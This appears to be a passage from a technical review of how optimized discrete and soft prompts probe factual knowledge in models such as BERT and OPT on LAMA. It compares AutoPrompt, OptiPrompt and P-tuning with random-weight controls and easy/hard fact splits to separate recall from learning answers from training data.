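If garbled prompts were another way of expressing a relation, a model might process them much as it does English. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, tested this on LAMA with the 350-million and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of OPT, a left-to-right model. They compared five-token AutoPrompt prompts, up to ten per relation from separate runs, with paraphrases written or checked by people. They kept only relations for which every kind of prompt had at least one version above 10% accuracy, leaving 21 relations for the smaller model and 24 for the larger.

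| | OPT-350m, human prompts | OPT-350m, AutoPrompt | OPT-1.3b, human prompts | OPT-1.3b, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.5% | 43.4% | 28.8% | 46.1% |
| Perplexity | 600 | 40,900 | 400 | 30,300 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 40,900 means each token was about as hard to predict as a random draw from 40,900 possibilities, and OPT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens. For OPT, these prompts are nearly as unpredictable as random strings, yet they produce more correct answers than English prompts do.

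Kervadec and colleagues also recorded which units in the network's feed-forward layers became active. Earlier research suggests that these layers store much of a model's knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 100, the active units overlapped by 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and by 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. Human prompts with more overlap also produced the same answers more often. Between human and AutoPrompt prompts, this correlation nearly disappeared, at 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger.

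They then looked for units typical of each kind of prompt and listed the tokens that activate them most. For the smaller model, the human list consists of ordinary words such as "noticed" and "really", while the AutoPrompt list contains many programming terms, such as "iterator" and "filename". The contrast is striking, but only four units in each model met the criteria for AutoPrompt. In the larger model, the AutoPrompt list had more ordinary words, and the overlap with human prompts tended to be higher.

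These results are some evidence against the idea that an odd prompt is just a better way to ask the same question. If it reached the same stored fact by the same route, the activations should resemble those for the English version more closely. But the results don't show that the two prompts draw on different knowledge, because a model could reach the same knowledge by different routes. Kervadec and colleagues leave open why the garbled prompts work better, but they did find that training matters, since AutoPrompt's prompts scored 0% in nearly all cases on copies of OPT with random weights.

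The opening example from Kervadec and colleagues suggests one reason for the higher accuracy. For the continent relation, AutoPrompt found "x Antarctica = sequelsStationrough ___", which was more accurate than "x belongs to the continent of ___". AutoPrompt's version contains "Antarctica", the answer to 72% of LAMA's continent questions, and Shin and colleagues' filter would have ruled it out. Kervadec and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for frequent and rare answers, so it is unclear how much of the 14- to 17-point advantage arose the same way.

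### Shuffled prompts and other models

AutoPrompt's prompts depend heavily on token order, even though they may look like bags of keywords. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the five tokens at random, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 50.1% to an average of 11.5%. Deleting only the last token also caused a large drop.

Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, ran similar tests with RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the CommitmentBank dataset, shuffling the tokens lowered AutoPrompt's accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%, while a handwritten prompt's accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 92.7%. On MNLI, a larger and more varied dataset, AutoPrompt lost 3.4 points and the handwritten prompt lost 6.2, but AutoPrompt's accuracy before shuffling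 was only 37.7%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Prompts from CommitmentBank scored 36.1% on MNLI, and prompts from MNLI scored 42.9% on CommitmentBank.

Sensitivity to word order is weak evidence about whether a searched prompt has recovered knowledge or fits quirks of its training examples. Handwritten prompts are a poor baseline in Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments because, in that condition, RoBERTa itself was also trained on the task and hardly needed the prompt. It kept most of its CommitmentBank accuracy even with every prompt word deleted. Ordinary text can also be fragile. In the Pythia experiments, shuffling natural prompts destroyed the original output about as thoroughly as shuffling garbled ones.

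Testing a prompt on other models is a better way to tell whether it exploits the quirks of one network. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested the AutoPrompt prompts found with BERT-base on their other 14 models. Average accuracy was 25.2%, compared with 21.1% for handwritten prompts and about 31.5% for prompts optimized on each model separately. Models closely related to BERT-base did best. BERT-large scored 47.0% with BERT-base's prompts, while the medium-sized GPT-2 scored only 14.4%.

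The search doesn't always help, even on the model it uses. GPT-2's two largest versions scored lower with their own AutoPrompt prompts than with the handwritten ones (12.9% against 15.5%, and 15.4% against 17.0%).

Rakotonirina and colleagues improved transfer by using BERT-base to generate candidate replacement tokens and T5-large, a model of another type, to select among them. The average score over all 15 models rose from 26.9% to 29.5%, although BERT-base's score dropped to 41.1%. The share of real English words in the prompts also rose slightly, from 81.7% to 86.0%. Mixing models did not always help, since T5-large paired with GPT-2 did worse than T5-large alone.

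The garbled instructions from Vicuna transferred more widely. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of them to other chat models of the time and had GPT-4 rate how well each response fitted the original instruction. Gemini Pro received the top rating on 75 of them, GPT-4 on 62, and Claude 3 Haiku on only 36. Vicuna-7B received it on 71.

So the tokens' effect does not depend only on quirks of one network. But successful transfer on LAMA still does not settle whether the prompts reveal knowledge or create it, and the same was true for LPAQA. The word "consecrated" should make "bishop" a likelier answer for any model trained on enough English. Always giving the most frequent answer would have scored 26.9% on this set of facts, slightly more than the average for the 14 other models using BERT-base's prompts.

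## Soft prompts and the claim that knowledge is cheap to elicit

AutoPrompt can only build prompts from tokens in BERT's vocabulary, although BERT accepts any input vector. In 2021, several groups dropped this restriction and adjusted the input vectors directly, creating what researchers call soft prompts. With soft prompts, BERT-base scored about 50% on LAMA, and two of the groups concluded that language models contain far more knowledge than people had thought.

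### How training adjusts the vectors

OptiPrompt, developed by Zhong and colleagues, is the simplest version. Its template is AutoPrompt's with vectors in the slots:

x V₁ V₂ V₃ V₄ V₅ ___

All the facts of a relation use the same five vectors, which start out random. BERT runs on a batch of training facts and gives each correct object some probability at the blank. The loss for relation r is the average negative log probability of those objects:

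L_r = −(1/|D_r|) × Σ log P(o | t_r(s))

Here D_r is the set of training facts, the sum runs over their subjects s and objects o, and t_r(s) is the prompt with s filled in. The loss is about 3.0 if BERT gives every correct object a probability of 5%, and about 0.7 if it gives every one 50%. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the numbers in the five vectors slightly to lower the loss, while BERT's parameters stay frozen.

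The search is much more efficient than AutoPrompt because its steps are small, so it does not have to rerun BERT to check a list of candidate tokens.

For each relation, Zhong and colleagues trained on 800 of the facts that Shin and colleagues had collected and held out another 200 for development. They also tried starting from the handwritten prompts. For example, "x is ___ citizen" becomes x V₁ ___ V₂, where V₁ and V₂ start as BERT's vectors for "is" and "citizen".

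Each input vector in BERT-base has 768 numbers, so a soft prompt of five vectors has 3,840 adjustable numbers per relation. Stored at 32 bits each, these take up about 123,000 bits, compared with at most 75 bits for AutoPrompt's five tokens. Most of that precision is probably useless, but it is no longer safe to assume that the prompt is too small to hold many answers. Later experiments tested how much text a single vector can hold.

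### Mixtures of soft prompts

Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, gave an example of why soft prompts might help. The prompt "x performed until his death in y" may work for the singer Cab Calloway, but it suits the painter Mary Cassatt badly, because she was a woman and not a performer. Tuning the vectors could weaken "performed" and "his" until the prompt works for both. Another solution is to have one prompt with "performed" and another with "painted". Qin and Eisner combined the two ideas in a mixture, which gives an answer y the probability

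P(y | x) = Σ w_t × P(y | x, t)

where the sum runs over the prompts t and the weights w_t add up to 1. Unlike in LPAQA's ensemble, one confident prompt can carry an answer to which the others give almost no chance. Training adjusts the vectors and the weights together.

Some runs initialized the soft prompts from LPAQA's mined prompts. With about 28 prompts per relation and about five tokens per prompt, this gives some 110,000 adjustable numbers per relation for BERT-base. Other runs kept the number of vectors and the positions of the blanks but replaced every word with a random vector.

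| Model and starting prompts | Before tuning | Input vectors tuned | All layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, mined | 34.1% | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| BERT-base, random | 0.7% | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| BERT-large, mined | 39.4% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| BERT-large, random | 2.3% | 49.4% | 51.3% |

For the last column, Qin and Eisner tuned the prompt's input vectors and also small additions to its internal states at every layer of the network, which multiplies the number of adjustable values for BERT-base by 13. Their headline scores of 50.7% and 48.1% come from this variant, which can change the internal states in ways that no input could. Their scores were only slightly lower when they tuned the input vectors alone.

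The weights contributed little. Adjusting only the weights raised BERT-large's score from 39.4% to 40.0%, while adjusting only the vectors raised it to 50.7%. Letting the weights depend on the subject, so that a prompt with "painted" might get more weight when the subject is a painter, also had little effect.

Even vectors that started at random rose from 0.7% to 47.3% with tuning, only 1.5 points below those that started as phrases from Wikipedia. Training a single prompt took a few minutes at most. Qin and Eisner concluded that earlier work had underestimated the factual knowledge in language models, and that this knowledge is "cheap to elicit".

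Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) drew much the same conclusion in *GPT Understands, Too* from a similar method, P-tuning, in which a small extra network generates the vectors. BERT-base scored 48.3% with P-tuning. MegatronLM, a left-to-right model with 11 billion parameters, scored 23.1% with handwritten prompts and 64.2% with P-tuning. Both MegatronLM scores are for the roughly 29,000 LAMA facts whose answers are single tokens for both GPT and BERT.

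### Where the random start gets its score

The random start shows that tuning doesn't require a good initial wording. But random vectors carry no information about birthplaces or religions, so whatever the tuned prompt adds about a relation must come from the training facts. Those facts indicate which relation is being tested, much as a few examples would show a person what kind of answer to give in a quiz. They also reveal which answers are common and which names tend to go with them. The conclusion that knowledge is easy to elicit depends on whether identifying the relation accounts for most of the tuned prompt's success.

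There is some evidence that much of the improvement from soft prompts comes from knowledge the model already had. In the P-tuning experiments, GPT-2 reached 46.5% with 345 million parameters and 54.4% with 1.5 billion, and the larger MegatronLM reached 64.2%, although handwritten prompts had scored between 20% and 24% on all three. If the answers came only from the facts used to train the prompts, model size should matter much less. Larger models may also be better at learning from those facts, but it seems likely that they had already stored more knowledge.

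The tuned prompts also depend on the question's subject. Newman, Choubey and Rajani (2021), in *P-Adapters*, trained small networks that turn an ordinary question into a soft prompt. BERT-base scored 25.8% when the network rewrote every vector of the question, including the subject's. Leaving the subject's vectors unchanged raised the score by 13 points. Rewriting those vectors would not matter if the prompts only produced default answers, but it would if the model were guessing from the subject's name.

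Other results suggest that the training facts supply some of the answers. Liu and colleagues compared P-tuning with fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters on the same facts. BERT-base scored 52.3% with P-tuning and 51.6% with fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-tuning may damage stored facts, while a prompt draws them out intact. But fine-tuning can learn which answers are common, and a prompt tuned on the same facts to a similar score may have learned much the same thing. Zhong and colleagues also found that tuned prompts produced correct answers from a network with random weights.

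An experiment with coin flips shows how a soft prompt can carry information from its training data into a model. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict sequences of flips. Each sequence came from a coin with its own bias, so the networks learned to estimate the bias from the flips so far. The researchers then searched for a prefix of six inputs that would prepare a network for a coin with a bias of 20%.

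They tried every possible sequence of six real flips. The ideal estimate after n flips with h heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so six flips can put it at 12.5% or 25% but never at 20%, and the next few flips will still shift it considerably. Six tuned vectors did better than any real sequence, and the network's predictions became about as good as predictions for that coin can be. The tuning data, not the network, supplied the information about which coin was coming, and the vectors put the network into a state that six real flips could not produce. A soft prompt for native languages might carry a strong bias toward French in the same way.

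The coin experiment also showed a limit to soft prompts. When the coin's bias could be either 20% or 80%, no soft prompt made the pretrained network predict optimally, while changing its weights could. Soft prompts therefore can't teach a model everything, but a preference for a few common answers is a much smaller change than learning to predict this coin.

### Answers missing from the training facts

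In an appendix, Qin and Eisner report a test that distinguishes between the two explanations better than their main results do. In their ordinary split, no fact appears in both the training and test sets, but many answers do. They divided the facts again so that no answer appears in more than one set. If "French" is an answer in the training set, it is never the right answer in the test set, so a prompt that has learned to favor it gains no accuracy on the test.

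| Model, mined prompts | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain | Gain with shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.9% | 23.0% | 4.1 points | 16.6 points |
| BERT-large | 23.8% | 27.0% | 3.2 points | 12.2 points |

About a quarter of the absolute gain remains, but this comparison is a little unfair to soft prompts because the starting scores are lower too. Relative to its starting score, BERT-base improved by 22% instead of 49%, a bit less than half the original improvement. Most of what tuning added on the ordinary split still seems to depend on having seen the answers before.

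Qin and Eisner take the remaining gain as a sign that their method generalizes. The gain may even understate how much knowledge the prompts recover, because training raises the probability of answers that are all wrong in this test. However, some of the gain could come from prompts that encourage BERT to copy a word from the subject, as in (Chevrolet Impala, manufacturer, Chevrolet). Copying can work on new answers too, and Zhong and colleagues noticed that OptiPrompt does well on some facts where copying works.

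The appendix reports results only for prompts that started as mined phrases, not for those that started as random vectors, which are the whole basis for the word "cheap". It is quite possible that random vectors would do nearly as well on this test too, but the published results don't show whether they would.

A milder test keeps the answers but makes each one equally frequent. Newman and colleagues trained one soft prompt per relation by P-tuning and scored 49.6% on the usual LAMA facts, compared with an average of 15.7% for a large collection of natural-language prompts. On facts with evenly spread answers, the scores fell to 23.8% and 6.9%. Half of the gain remains, perhaps because having learned which answers are possible still helps.

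### Soft prompts do worse on capitals

LAMA's two relations between places and their capitals provide a similar test without any special split, since almost every answer occurs only once. Zhong and colleagues report these scores for BERT-base:

| Prompts | Capitals (one-to-one) | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | All | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 68.0% | 32.4% | 24.7% | 31.1% | 21.8% |
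| AutoPrompt | 58.0% | 46.5% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 31.3% |
| OptiPrompt, 5 random vectors | 49.6% | 53.1% | 39.4% | 47.6% | 37.5% |
| OptiPrompt, 10 random vectors | 60.7% | 53.2% | 39.2% | 48.1% | 37.9% |
| OptiPrompt, handwritten start | 59.6% | 54.1% | 40.1% | 48.6% | 38.4% |

The best version of OptiPrompt gets 48.6% on LAMA and 38.4% on LAMA-UHN, six to seven points more than AutoPrompt on each. On capitals it gets 59.6%, while the handwritten prompts get 68.0%.

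Zhong and colleagues suspect that very few prompts work well for capitals and that gradient descent has trouble finding them. The 11-point difference between five and ten random vectors fits that explanation. But the version in the last row started from the handwritten prompts, which already scored 68.0%, and training made them worse. Learning the capitals of some countries does not help with the capitals of others, so training could only make the prompt better or worse at retrieving capitals already stored in the model. Here it apparently overfitted the prompt to the training facts.

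An optimized prompt's score may not be the best estimate of what a model knows, because the same method can overstate the model's knowledge of one relation and understate its knowledge of another.

Results on the other relations vary. On place of birth, OptiPrompt scores 20.6% and the handwritten prompt 21.1%. On musical genre, the score rises from 0.8% to 63.6%, but always answering "jazz" would get about 55%. Some gains are much harder to explain by guessing. On the administrative region a place lies in, accuracy rises from 23.3% to 41.4%, although the most frequent training answer is right less than 1% of the time. On the facts that Zhong and colleagues could not guess from the training data, OptiPrompt scores 33.0%, compared with 24.3% for the handwritten prompts. That gain of 8.7 points is more than three times AutoPrompt's, so soft prompts probably do recover some knowledge that the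 handwritten ones miss. However, the gain is only about half of the 17.5 points that soft prompts add on LAMA as a whole.

### Nearest words are a poor guide

A soft prompt has no words to inspect, whereas a reader of an AutoPrompt prompt can at least notice that "consecrated" comes right before the blank. The obvious substitute is to find the token whose vector is closest to each tuned vector. Qin and Eisner did this for the instruments that musicians play, and found words such as "song", "saxophonist" and "guitar". The topic is recognizable, but the words do not form meaningful phrases and do little to explain why BERT would answer with an instrument.

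Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can be completely misleading. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, and added a second term to the loss:

loss = task loss + γ × (squared distance to the chosen text) / (number of vectors)

The chosen text had nothing to do with the task, and γ sets how strongly training pulls the prompt toward it. The experiments used 62 such texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. On four of the five tasks, the words nearest the trained prompt had an overlap of at least 94% with the chosen text. The prompts lost about 1.5% of their accuracy on average, or roughly one percentage point.

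One soft prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, whose nearest words were a line of C++ code, rated the sentiment of film reviews about as well as an unrestricted prompt. Prompts pulled toward a correct description of the task lost about as much accuracy as those pulled toward irrelevant text.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this with geometry. Each token's vector is the closest token vector to infinitely many points in the space around it. A deep network can respond very differently to two of those points, so many vectors can work well for a task even though the nearest word is unrelated to it. The effect was stronger in larger models. On one task, the largest GPT-2 model lost only 0.2% of its accuracy, compared with 1.2% for the smallest.

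Khashabi and colleagues trained these prompts to be wayward. The experiment proves that such prompts exist, but ordinary training may well produce more informative ones. In some of the examples, where the match with the chosen text was slightly looser, the word "terrible" appeared, which is one of the task's labels. With prompts of only four vectors, the researchers could not both get close to the chosen text and keep the accuracy, so the result may apply less to OptiPrompt's five. They also did not test factual recall. Still, checking a soft prompt's nearest words cannot rule out that the prompt supplies answers.

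Later methods use the model itself to interpret soft prompts. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) copied a soft prompt's internal states into a second run of the same model, where the surrounding text was a request to describe a task. For a prompt that sorts news, one Llama 2 model described the task as identifying an article's topic and correctly listed the four categories. More accurate prompts tended to yield better descriptions.

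They then used the method on prompts trained with SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI go with certain labels merely because of how people wrote the examples. These words began to appear in the descriptions early in training, and when one did, the model also tended to predict the matching label too often. This is direct evidence that soft prompts pick up accidental patterns from their training data, although SNLI is a different task from LAMA.

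The most recent attempt still recovers only part of what a soft prompt contains. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to translate soft prompts into English instructions. They tested the translations as prompts on tasks the translator had not seen, and scored the outputs from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the expected outputs. The soft prompts averaged about 0.70 and the translations 0.22, which is 32% of the soft prompts' score.

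Some of that gap arises because the translator sometimes gets the task entirely wrong. But instructions written by people also scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. The soft prompts had learned something from their 450 examples per task that a task description leaves out. This could be the format of the answers, a method for finding them, or how often each one occurs. The translator learned from task descriptions, so it is unlikely to mention any of these. For example, it might correctly write that a soft prompt's task is to name a person's native language, but omit that the prompt also makes "French" a much more likely answer.

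## Prompt search on a network that knows nothing

A network with random weights stores no facts, so if a prompt gets correct answers from it, those answers must come from the prompt search. Zhong and colleagues tested this in the study that introduced OptiPrompt, and their soft prompts scored 19.9% on a copy of BERT-base with random weights.

The study's subtitle, "Learning vs. Learning to Recall", distinguishes two ways prompt search can raise the score on held-out facts. In learning, the search takes information about the answers from the training facts, such as that most of the places in the continent relation are in Antarctica. In learning to recall, it uses those facts only to find an input that brings out what the model has already stored. The lower-bound argument accounts only for learning to recall.

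### Guessing held-out facts without a language model

Zhong and colleagues first checked how many LAMA answers they could predict from the training facts alone, with no language model involved. Always giving the majority answer scores 17.3%. They then fitted a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that also looks at the words in the subject's name. For a subject whose name consists of the tokens w_1 to w_n, each possible object o gets the score

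score(o) = P(o | r) × P(w_1 | o) × … × P(w_n | o)

P(o | r) is the share of relation r's training facts that have o as their object. The other factors measure how typical each token is of subjects with that object:

P(w | o) = (count(o, w) + 1) / Σ (count(o, v) + 1)

Here count(o, w) is the number of times token w occurs in the names of subjects whose object is o, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Adding 1 to each count keeps a single unfamiliar token from reducing the score to zero. (Zhong and colleagues write this factor as P(o | w), but dividing by a sum over tokens makes it the probability of the token given the object.)

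The BMW M Coupe can serve as an example, with made-up counts. Of 800 training facts, 70 have Honda as the manufacturer and 20 have BMW. All 20 BMW names contain "BMW", two contain "M" and one contains "Coupe". Three Honda names contain "Coupe", and none contains "BMW" or "M". Subject names average 3.7 tokens, so the BMW names total about 74 tokens and the Honda names about 259. Smoothing adds about 30,000 to each total.

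| Factor | BMW | Honda |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training facts | 20/800 | 70/800 |
| "BMW" | 21/30,074 | 1/30,259 |
| "M" | 3/30,074 | 1/30,259 |
| "Coupe" | 2/30,074 | 4/30,259 |

The large denominators nearly cancel. Honda starts out 3.5 times as likely as BMW, and "Coupe" doubles that ratio to 7. But "M" favors BMW by a factor of 3 and "BMW" by a factor of 21, for a combined factor of 63, so BMW ends up about nine times as likely as Honda.

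The real classifier also gets this car right. Its only information about cars is which words went with which objects in the training facts, and it can't detect that the answer appears in the name. For the Porsche Cayenne it predicts "Honda", probably because the training facts included too few Porsches, whereas BERT predicts the correct answer with the handwritten prompt.

| Relations | Majority answer | Naive Bayes |
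|---|---|---|
| One subject per object | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Many subjects per object | 23.2% | 28.6% |
| Many subjects, many objects | 11.0% | 21.8% |
| Manufacturer | 8.9% | 62.0% |
| Member of | 2.2% | 59.6% |
| All 41 relations | 17.3% | 24.6% |

In the "member of" relation, the classifier learns that anything with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, probably belongs to FIFA. If a prompt picks up that rule from the training facts, a correct answer is no evidence that BERT knew anything about the Ghana Football Association.

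Overall, counting words gets within 6.5 points of BERT-base with handwritten prompts. On capitals, though, both classifiers are useless.

### Soft prompts on random weights

To test whether a prompt can use these patterns in the training facts, Zhong and colleagues gave every parameter in the network a new random value and ran the same prompt search. They modeled this random-model control on similar checks for classifiers trained on a network's internal states. In one of those checks, from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave words random labels to see how much a classifier learns by itself.

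They compared four networks on the LAMA facts whose answers are a single token for every network, and collected new training facts to match. ALBERT and RoBERTa are both related to BERT. They also compared the results with fine-tuning on the same training facts.

| Network | AutoPrompt, trained | AutoPrompt, random | OptiPrompt, trained | OptiPrompt, random | Fine-tuning, trained | Fine-tuning, random |
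|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 44.6% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 51.9% | 19.8% |
| BERT-large | 44.5% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 19.3% | 54.9% | 19.6% |
| RoBERTa | 38.6% | 0.0% | 47.8% | 19.6% | 52.3% | 21.4% |
| ALBERT | 33.2% | 0.0% | 44.6% | 16.9% | 52.8% | 21.1% |

OptiPrompt reaches 19.9% accuracy on a randomly initialized BERT-base, which knows no facts. This is a direct counterexample to the argument that prompt accuracy is a lower bound on what a network knows. Shin and colleagues had preferred prompts to trained classifiers because classifiers are prone to false positives, but here optimized prompts produce thousands of them.

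BERT-base's two OptiPrompt scores differ by 30.9 points, which is close to the 30.6% that the handwritten prompts score on the same facts, but this is probably a coincidence. As with the constant answer, subtracting one score from the other excludes facts that BERT may also know.

The control is more useful for comparing networks. With soft prompts, the trained BERT-large beats the trained BERT-base by 1.9 points, but the random BERT-large does slightly worse than the random BERT-base. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT-large stores 1% or 2% more of the facts, since it doesn't seem any better at picking up patterns from the training data.

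On the full LAMA set, OptiPrompt averages 16.6% accuracy over the 41 relations when applied to randomly initialized copies of BERT-base. Giving the majority answer accounts for 15.9 of those points. Always giving that answer would score slightly higher, at 17.3%.

| Relation | Handwritten, trained | OptiPrompt, trained | OptiPrompt, random | Fine-tuning, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 25.4% | 86.3% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
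| Position played | 0.5% | 44.0% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Native language | 72.2% | 86.8% | 60.1% | 60.5% |
| Languages spoken | 65.0% | 76.1% | 25.3% | 28.2% |
| Manufacturer | 85.5% | 87.3% | 8.9% | 70.2% |
| Capital of | 73.8% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For athletes' positions, a soft prompt does almost as well on a BERT with random weights as on a trained one. For capitals, it gets no answers right on the random network, so its score of 56.7% on the trained one must reflect something BERT learned in training.

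The manufacturer row shows a limit of soft prompts. Fine-tuning a random network teaches it which names go with which companies, but the soft prompt finds only the majority answer. The one clear exception is languages spoken, where the prompt makes the random network answer sometimes "English" and sometimes "French", and only 7.3 of its 25.3 points come from the majority answer. Zhong and colleagues can't tell whether the prompted network is using the names or choosing between the two languages more or less at random.

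### Randomizing only the word vectors

It is hard to optimize a prompt for a network with random weights, so the random-model control may underestimate how much a prompt can learn. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran a second control in which they randomized only the vectors that represent tokens. BERT uses the same vectors to score its answers, so this also randomized its output layer, but all the layers in between kept their trained weights.

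This erases what BERT had learned about individual words, so the vector for "bishop" is no longer related to the one for "church". But each token still has the same vector every time it occurs, so a search can use the training facts to link "football" with FIFA.

OptiPrompt averages 20.3% in this setting. Answers other than the majority one account for 4.4 of those points, compared with 0.7 on the fully random network. On "member of", its score rises from 2.2% to 45.8%. So a soft prompt can exploit subtler patterns than the majority answer when the network has trained layers.

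*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the reverse kind of control, which keeps the trained word vectors and randomizes the layers above them. In one test on Pythia-160m, a small open model, a probe predicted the locations of places from the network's internal states. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. The trained layers improved on this only slightly, although by the last layers they did clearly better than 100 randomized networks. Anyone who compared the probe only with random guessing would have credited the layers with structure that was already in their input.

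Results from such controls vary widely. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for trained and randomized networks when a program rates how interpretable their features are. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses a different method to find features. On random copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 candidates reached the required score, but on a random Mistral 7B, 11 did. Both studies tested internal features rather than searched prompts, so their results are weak evidence of how a prompt search would perform on the same models.

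### Why a score of zero does not clear AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt scores 0% on the random BERT-base. At first glance, this suggests that its prompts don't supply answers and that its score on the trained network comes entirely from recall.

The "bishop" prompt shows why that doesn't follow. It works because BERT learned in training to associate "consecrated" with "bishop". In a random network, no token has a learned association with an answer, so the search has none to use. A soft prompt depends less on these associations because its vectors can take any values. Zhong and colleagues likewise suspect that AutoPrompt fails because the random network is too hard to optimize for.

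Restoring the trained layers makes a difference. With only the word vectors randomized, AutoPrompt averages 4.0%. It reaches 57.5% on continents, 30.3% on athletes' positions and 27.6% on musical genre, all by giving the majority answer. On occupation it gets 8.9% by answering "actor" for almost a quarter of the subjects. Its other common answers there include "jet", "wool" and "smart", so it clearly hasn't learned which words are occupations.

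*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports the same problem with soft prompts on GPT-2. One of its tasks was to label words by part of speech, such as noun or verb.

| Task | Trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real parts of speech | 94.28% | 13.14% | 12.58% |
| Random labels | 74.48% | 7.66% | 6.58% |

In the first row, prompts do very well on the trained network and learn almost nothing on the random one, which appears to be strong evidence in their favor. For the second row, Li and colleagues gave every distinct word a random label, which GPT-2 could not have learned in its original training. The prompt still reached 74.48% on the trained network, all of which must have come from the training examples.

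So a trained network can make it much easier for a prompt to learn new information, and a test on random weights can miss nearly all of that learning. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to LAMA, because Li and colleagues used a prompt with 200 adjustable positions and about 116,000 training examples, far more than OptiPrompt's five vectors and 800 facts. Still, a low score on a random network is weak evidence that a method only recalls what the trained network already knows.

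### Separating easy facts from hard ones

The random controls show that prompts can learn answers, but not how much of the trained BERT's gain comes from this. To investigate, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA's 34,039 facts into easy and hard. They counted a fact as easy if at least one of three models fitted to the training facts predicted it correctly: the Naive Bayes classifier, and two fine-tuned BERTs, one that started with random weights and one that started with random word vectors. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones.

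| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt beats the handwritten prompts by 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. Easy facts make up 31% of the total and hard ones 69%, so their contributions to the overall gain, from 31.1% to 48.6%, are roughly

easy: 0.31 × 34.1 = 10.6 points

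hard: 0.69 × 8.7 = 6.0 points

This rough estimate is not from the study. Its two parts add up to 16.6 points instead of the reported 17.5 because it weights by the number of facts, while Zhong and colleagues average over relations. Counting facts relation by relation gives about 4,200 extra correct answers on easy facts and 2,000 on hard ones, or 12.4 and 5.8 points. By either calculation, about two-thirds of the gain is on facts that a model could have guessed from the training data. For AutoPrompt, the first calculation gives 8.3 points on easy facts and 1.7 on hard ones.

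Musical genre, continent and athletes' positions account for about a third of the easy gains, and each has one very common answer.

About a fifth of the gains on hard facts come from citizenship and religion, where the handwritten templates read naturally with an adjective but LAMA's answers are nouns. These gains are probably recall, but they don't require soft prompts. On the hard citizenship facts, the handwritten prompt scores 0.0%, LPAQA's plain-English prompt "x is a citizen of ___" scores 31.9%, and OptiPrompt scores 39.0%.

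### What the split can't settle

BERT may also have learned some of the easy facts in pretraining. With the handwritten prompts, which were not optimized on training facts, it gets 94.7% of the easy manufacturer facts right. It correctly predicts BMW as the maker of the BMW E9 with all four kinds of prompt, and Naive Bayes makes the same prediction. Treating every easy fact as a guess would therefore underestimate what BERT learned.

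A guessable fact can also be wrongly classed as hard, because the label only means that three particular models failed to predict it. With random word vectors, which remove the network's knowledge of words, OptiPrompt still gives the right capital for 11.8% of the 702 places in the capital relation, or about 83. Only two of the 702 facts count as easy, so nearly all of these correct answers are for hard facts. The prompt probably makes the trained layers copy a word from the subject, which works for facts such as (Sarajevo Canton, capital, Sarajevo).

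A trained BERT has further advantages that none of the three models had. It may recognize a name as Norwegian, for example, and combine that with a preference for capital cities that the prompt learned from the training facts. For the workplace of the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup, the handwritten prompt and LPAQA's produce "London", AutoPrompt's produces "Copenhagen" and OptiPrompt's produces the correct "Oslo". OptiPrompt's answer may come from a fact about Hagerup stored in BERT, or it may be a good guess based on his name.

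The split also can't explain why an individual answer is right. Zhong and colleagues list four possible sources: the frequency of the answer, a pattern linking names to answers in the training facts, BERT's general knowledge of words, and actual knowledge of the subject. Several can apply at once. OptiPrompt and Naive Bayes both correctly identify Dude Harlino as an actor, while AutoPrompt gives the majority answer, "politician". Something in the name seems to have suggested "actor", but the prediction alone can't confirm that.

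Learning from the training facts also causes some errors. BERT correctly predicts "Europe" as the continent of the Welsh mountain Snowdon with LPAQA's prompt, but predicts "Antarctica" with both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt.

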